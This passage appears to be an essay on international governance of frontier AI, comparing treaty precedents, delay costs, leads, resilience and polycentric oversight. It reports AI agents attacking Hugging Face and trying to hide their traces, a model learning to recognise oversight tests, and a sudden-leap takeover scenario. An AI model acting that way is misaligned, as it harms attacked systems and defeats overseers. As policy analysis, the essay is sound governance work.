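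The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who can visit any member at short notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and lost some of its rights as a member only years later. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but the Syrian case suggests it is not enough. This may be why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight alone.

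### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Companies used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The protocol has eliminated about 98% of these substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, and every country that ever made them in significant amounts has joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much of the controlled chemicals they produce and trade, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the authorities there tightened enforcement.

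Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost customers and suppliers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, money from a shared fund. The protocol is an example of the self-enforcing treaty that Barrett describes, in which countries do better by joining.

Substitutes were just as important to the Montreal Protocol. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them could also sell the replacements. Some replacements turned out to warm the climate, so members phased those out too. They shortened the timetable after a 2007 study, according to Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*. A two-thirds majority can speed up existing cuts without each country having to ratify the change. An AI treaty would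 need a similar procedure to keep a compute cap up to date.

The public was also frightened. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and people understood the link to skin cancer. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits consumer boycotts, along with science, public policy and new technology.

### How frontier AI compares

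Six conditions seem to separate the more successful treaties from the failures. The table scores the four treaties that took effect, and an agreement on frontier AI, on each condition. The scores are judgements, and there are too few cases to work out how much each condition matters.

| Condition | Ozone chemicals | Missiles | Spread of nuclear weapons | Germ weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
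| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, at the frontier |
| Visible activity | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes | No | Partly; allies' protection | Partly; other weapons | Few |
| Low military value | Yes | Only for extra missiles | No | Disputed | No |
| Gains from joining | Trade and aid | Limits on the rival | Civilian technology | Few | Possibly chips |
| Shared fright | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Growing, but uneven |

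The American and Chinese companies at the frontier of AI are few enough to negotiate with, but their small number helps less if any model above a fixed level of capability is dangerous.

Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus from satellite images, much as Cold War analysts counted missile silos. But small-scale research on algorithms is as hard to find as a biological weapons laboratory, so inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, as Western governments depended on defectors to learn about the Soviet programme.

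A company that stopped building more capable models could still sell its existing ones, and specialised systems could continue to improve in fields such as drug discovery. However, existing AI cannot provide the scientific and economic gains that developers expect from more powerful systems, whereas replacements for CFCs only had to do the same jobs, such as cooling refrigerators.

AI's military value is the biggest obstacle to a similar treaty. The Pentagon fought Anthropic in court rather than accept limits on how it could use Claude, and the US and Chinese governments both see AI as central to their rivalry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries can restrict a weapon of great military value, but it mainly restricted those that did not yet have the weapon.

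Some countries would gain more than others from joining an AI treaty. Access to advanced chips could attract China, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules attracted members, but the United States already has them. Smaller countries might join to get access to safe AI systems, as many joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to get civilian nuclear technology.

Fear of AI has grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but no AI accident has yet affected the public as much as Hiroshima or the ozone hole did. Even Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement in 1946, when both superpowers feared each other as well as atomic war.

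Frontier AI therefore resembles missiles when it needs a huge data centre, and biological weapons when it needs only a small team with a good idea. It also resembles ozone-depleting chemicals in how much treaty members could gain from controlling trade. A treaty might limit the largest training runs fairly well and still miss much of the research.

### The objection that AI is software

Many people doubt that any of these precedents apply, because AI is general-purpose, privately built and mostly software. Zaidi and Dafoe, who use nuclear history as a guide to AI, accept much of this argument. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead AI development. AI is also already useful across the economy, so controlling its supply chain would probably disrupt more businesses than nuclear controls did.

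Private ownership is the least serious of these problems. Private companies made CFCs, and chemical companies accept international inspectors. AI's wide range of uses is a harder problem. The International Science Council points out that ozone chemicals were an easier target than greenhouse gases, which come from almost every part of the economy. General limits on AI could meet the same resistance as limits on fossil fuels, although a treaty covering only the largest training runs would affect far fewer companies.

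The usual reply to the point about software is that AI runs on scarce chips, which governments can trace from a small number of factories. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar bottleneck. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, so the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium.

This reply works well for new frontier models but less well for finished ones, because a finished model's weights can spread in seconds and run on far fewer chips than it took to train them.

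Chips also become a weaker bottleneck over time. A given bomb design needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1970, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. Governments could respond by lowering the threshold at which owners must declare their chips, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

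## The case against central global control

Some critics distrust global control of AI because it could put inspectors in universities and ordinary businesses. Others worry more about the consequences of delay. They would rather rely on democracies having a lead in AI, on better defences, or on many institutions instead of one.

### What complete protection would require

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, and that the world as now organised would probably not survive drawing it. States cannot reliably stop every individual,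 or solve global problems when their own security is at stake. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The protection needed depends on who can use the technology. If only a few states can, an international body would have to be strong enough to restrain them. If almost anyone can, each state would have to watch its own people closely enough to stop an attack during preparation. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious activity. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

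Frontier AI is still developed mostly by a few powerful actors, so governments could control it without watching everyone. That would change if a small group could train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware or download one.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress may not continue. But Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause a catastrophe, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. And stopping progress everywhere would itself require a lot of global control.

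Bostrom's paper identifies a benefit of surveillance and global governance but leaves open whether that benefit outweighs the drawbacks. He does not recommend building the panopticon, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

### Capture and permanence

Bostrom also describes the main danger of such a system, which is that an extreme ideology or a special interest group could capture a world government and might then never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. People under a bad national government can at least compare it with others, and some can leave. The obedient automated forces that Amodei fears could also help a captured world government stay in power.

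A surveillance system could be dangerous even if its builders meant to keep it switched off, because a later government could turn it on. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but he doubts that governments could wait for a threat to appear before building the system. Building it would take years, and a new threat might leave them only days. His partial remedy is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve each use and officials see only the information they need. He leaves open how well this would work in practice.

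The best defence of an AI treaty is that it needs far less power than a world government. Inspectors could count chips and check large training runs without an army, a frontier model of their own or access to people's homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without taking over any country. But the agency could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and a body able to stop every secret AI project would need some of the powers that critics fear.

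Governments could give a treaty an expiry date, so that control ended unless members renewed it. This would guard against permanent control better than Scher and colleagues' draft, under which either the United States or China could block an end to the halt. But if renewal had to be unanimous, a single member could end the protection by refusing to renew.

Having no treaty could concentrate power too. If one company or country won the race by a wide margin, it might gain as much power as the global body that critics want to avoid, and face fewer legal limits.

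### What a year of delay costs

Delay also costs lives if AI would bring better medicine. A simple calculation shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world has 8.3 billion people, and about 63 million die each year.
- Transformative AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths. The benefits would arrive gradually, but moving the whole schedule back by a year costs about one year at the final level, or 31.5 million lives.
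- A catastrophe would kill everyone alive.
- Every death counts equally, and the calculation leaves out people not yet born.

A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.38 percentage points, which is 31.5 million divided by 8.3 billion. If the risk is 10% without the delay, the delay saves lives on average when it brings the risk below 9.62%.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk needed |
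| --- | --- |
| Basic case | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 points |
| A one-in-ten chance that the delay lasts 50 years | 2.2 points |
| The catastrophe would kill 15% of people, Bostrom's minimum for "devastation" | 2.5 points |

Measuring economic output gives a similar result. Suppose AI would raise world output by 30%, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of that higher output, equal to 65 years of today's output. A year's delay costs 0.3 years of today's output, so it breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3/65, or 0.46 percentage points. This figure would be much lower if the catastrophe were extinction and future generations were included.

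By these figures, a small reduction in risk is enough to justify a year's delay. In Gan's model of three racing labs, each extra year of development time lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points. But someone who puts the total risk at 0.3% could not justify a year's delay in the basic case, even if it removed the risk entirely.

The calculation also changes if a less careful developer uses the time to get ahead. Suppose a year's delay would lower a careful leader's risk from 10% to 8%, but might let a rival whose AI carries a 15% risk overtake it. If the loss from delay is still 0.38 percentage points, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 23%. A joint slowdown would reduce that chance, so this is a stronger argument against unilateral restraint than against a treaty.

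A pause could also last much longer than anyone intended. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress currently depends on a surge of investment. If a pause interrupted that surge, investors might leave, and progress would then depend only on the slow improvement of computer chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

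I find the warning about investors more convincing than the prediction of a near-permanent halt. Better algorithms have been another large source of progress, although that research also needs money. Developers could keep selling existing models during a pause, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay. But a six-week delay is weak evidence of how investors would react to one lasting several years.

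### Staying ahead and negotiating from strength

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI by scaling up quickly, protecting its supply chains and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing with it. Amodei now wants the democracies to slow down as well, but he still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

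This strategy is appealing because it does not rely on a rival's goodwill. A leader can use some of its lead to work on safety, and a government that is behind may accept limits it would refuse if it expected to win. Amodei also fears what an authoritarian government could do with a decisive advantage, and a treaty would not remove that danger if the government cheated.

A lead does not protect a country from its own mistakes, though. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on military technology by the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that superiority "is not synonymous with security", because complex new systems would produce accidents and unexpected effects. Pursuing a lead can also speed up the race and, like export controls, give Chinese leaders reason to doubt later offers of cooperation.

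Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the American lead is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could get only through a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

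Lifland's plan takes better account of the size of the lead, but its timing is also a problem, because arms-control talks can take years and a full pause could use up the American lead within months. American negotiators would then have to give China a reason to agree other than the prospect of losing, such as access to chips.

Companies face a similar choice. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. He wanted to keep open what he called "Plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies would build a lead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and work on safety until their rivals had almost caught up.

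Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate the world's AI, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side speed up so that others cannot get there first. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) asks what happens when several groups reason this way. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he answers that each would see the others as dangerous, leading to an arms race.

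Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, strongly disagrees with Alexander's position but quotes his reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This order is reasonable, but a company cannot acquire a lead at the last moment. It has to race now to keep Plan C available, which makes the mutual pause harder to get.

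A successful lead in AI could also end in central control. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one dominant superpower could stabilise the world by imposing its rules on everyone else. The objection that a global authority might be captured also applies to such a superpower, even if it is a democracy when it takes charge.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal", meaning comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. They would put much less effort into controlling who can build powerful AI, and they favour resilience, or society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

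The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops the case against central control in reply to a May 2026 essay by the journalist Derek Thompson. It argues that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the whole defence can fail at once. Open models follow closed ones within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stronger powers over research and publication.

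They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Officials imposed export controls, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Resilience would mean many separate measures instead of central control. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who didn't use AI. Automated tools have found security flaws faster than people for years, and defenders have benefited because they can use the same tools as attackers and have better access to their own systems.

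Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it had to use an open Chinese model instead. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* argues from this case that rules which bind only defenders will help attackers. A July 2026 letter signed by 235 companies adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure (described in Willison, 2026). Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips to run them.

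Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their view after the incidents of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyberattacks. They now call urgently for better ways to control AI agents, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also see standards for how companies run themselves as a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

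They still think AI's dangers will become visible before they become catastrophic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted strongly although the harm was small. This supports this view for the agents of summer 2026, but it is weaker evidence about later models, which may be better at avoiding detection.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also set a clear limit on the theory, calling it correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They distinguish open-ended research from tasks with easily checked answers, at which AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research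 papers that frontier agents wrote. They plan to repeat these tests regularly, and will need to, since new models have arrived every few weeks this autumn.

They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they do not think preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself. Their disagreement with treaty advocates is therefore partly about priorities. If a pause gave governments two years and they spent none of that time protecting hospitals or screening DNA orders, the world would be little safer from misuse when the pause ended.

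### Defensive technology and its worst case

Buterin (2023) argues in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. As an alternative to central control, he wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. If defence is cheap and widely available, people do not have to trust a central authority to protect them.

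The advances of 2026 have not changed Buterin's mind about central control. In his November essay, he acknowledges that AI went from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years, and says he has at most medium confidence in any of his views. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he would combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. It also reports that he supports splitting model weights, presumably so that no single organisation could run a model alone.

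Buterin himself has described the worst case for this approach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that if progress came in a sudden leap, whoever made it first might find all the other improvements before anyone else and "take over everything". Widely shared defences would then be too weak to stop the leader. Some attacks may also take far fewer resources than defending against them. A new pathogen could spread around the world before factories had made enough vaccine.

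Perhaps for this reason, Buterin does not completely rule out central measures. In January 2025 he outlined an emergency "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one company or country. This limits abuse better than a licensing system would, but three bodies could still stop most of the world's AI.

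Resilience is also necessary if prevention fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it would be impossible, people need to have already reduced the number of systems an AI could attack. RAND suggests that resilience may also give a country a strategic advantage, so governments have a selfish reason to invest in it without waiting for their rivals.

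### Many centres of control

Kapoor and Narayanan note that resilience requires "polycentric governance", in which many decision-makers work together. They also doubt that the American government is good at this, since it has to pass laws, fund local defences and coordinate many agencies, which is more complicated than issuing a presidential ban.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did the best-known work on polycentric governance. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed, in some cases for centuries, without a central authority. The lasting systems had clear rules about who could use the resource, and users helped write them. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and increased for repeat offenders. Where the resource was large, local bodies worked within regional ones, and each dealt with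 the problems that suited its size.

One of her cases was a groundwater basin near Los Angeles. Cities and companies had pumped out so much water that seawater began to seep in. They went to court, negotiated cuts that would take effect only if enough of them signed, and appointed a watermaster who published how much each user pumped. A new public district then taxed the pumping to pay for refilling the basin. No single body ran the whole arrangement, but courts and state law supported it.

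Ostrom later applied this thinking to climate change. She argued that cities, companies and countries should not wait for a perfect global treaty, because they could cut emissions and learn from each other now. She did not oppose a treaty, and she acknowledged that polluters could move to places with weaker rules. The same reasoning appeals to people who despair of global agreement on AI, particularly since Wilkinson and colleagues find that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

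Polycentric governance works best when people can see what others are doing and survive their own mistakes. Much of AI policy meets these conditions. California and the EU can try different reporting rules and compare the results, and hospitals can copy each other's defences. But penalties that start small and grow with each offence are little use if the first offence could cause a catastrophe, and people can't learn by trial and error if one error could kill everyone.

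Several overseers can still protect against such a risk if each of them can stop the same project. For example, suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance a year of starting a project that will end in catastrophe unless someone stops it. Suppose also, as in the table, that each overseer misses 20% of these projects, independently of the others.

| Oversight | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- |
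| One national regulator for each developer | 9.6% |
| A regulator, an embedded evaluator and international inspectors for each developer | 0.4% |
| All three for nine developers, none for the tenth | 5.3% |

Overlapping oversight helps a great deal when it covers every developer, but containing dangerous AI is a weakest-link problem, so one unsupervised developer brings back most of the risk. Overlap also helps less if the overseers share a weakness. For example, if all three relied on the same test and a model learned to recognise it, they would all miss the danger. Different tests and separate sources of information would therefore matter as much as the number of overseers.

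Ostrom's approach leaves room for a central body where a problem is global. For AI, that body could have a narrow job, such as making sure that every large training run has at least one competent outside overseer. Companies and national governments could handle the rest in different ways, and the central body would have much less power for anyone to capture.
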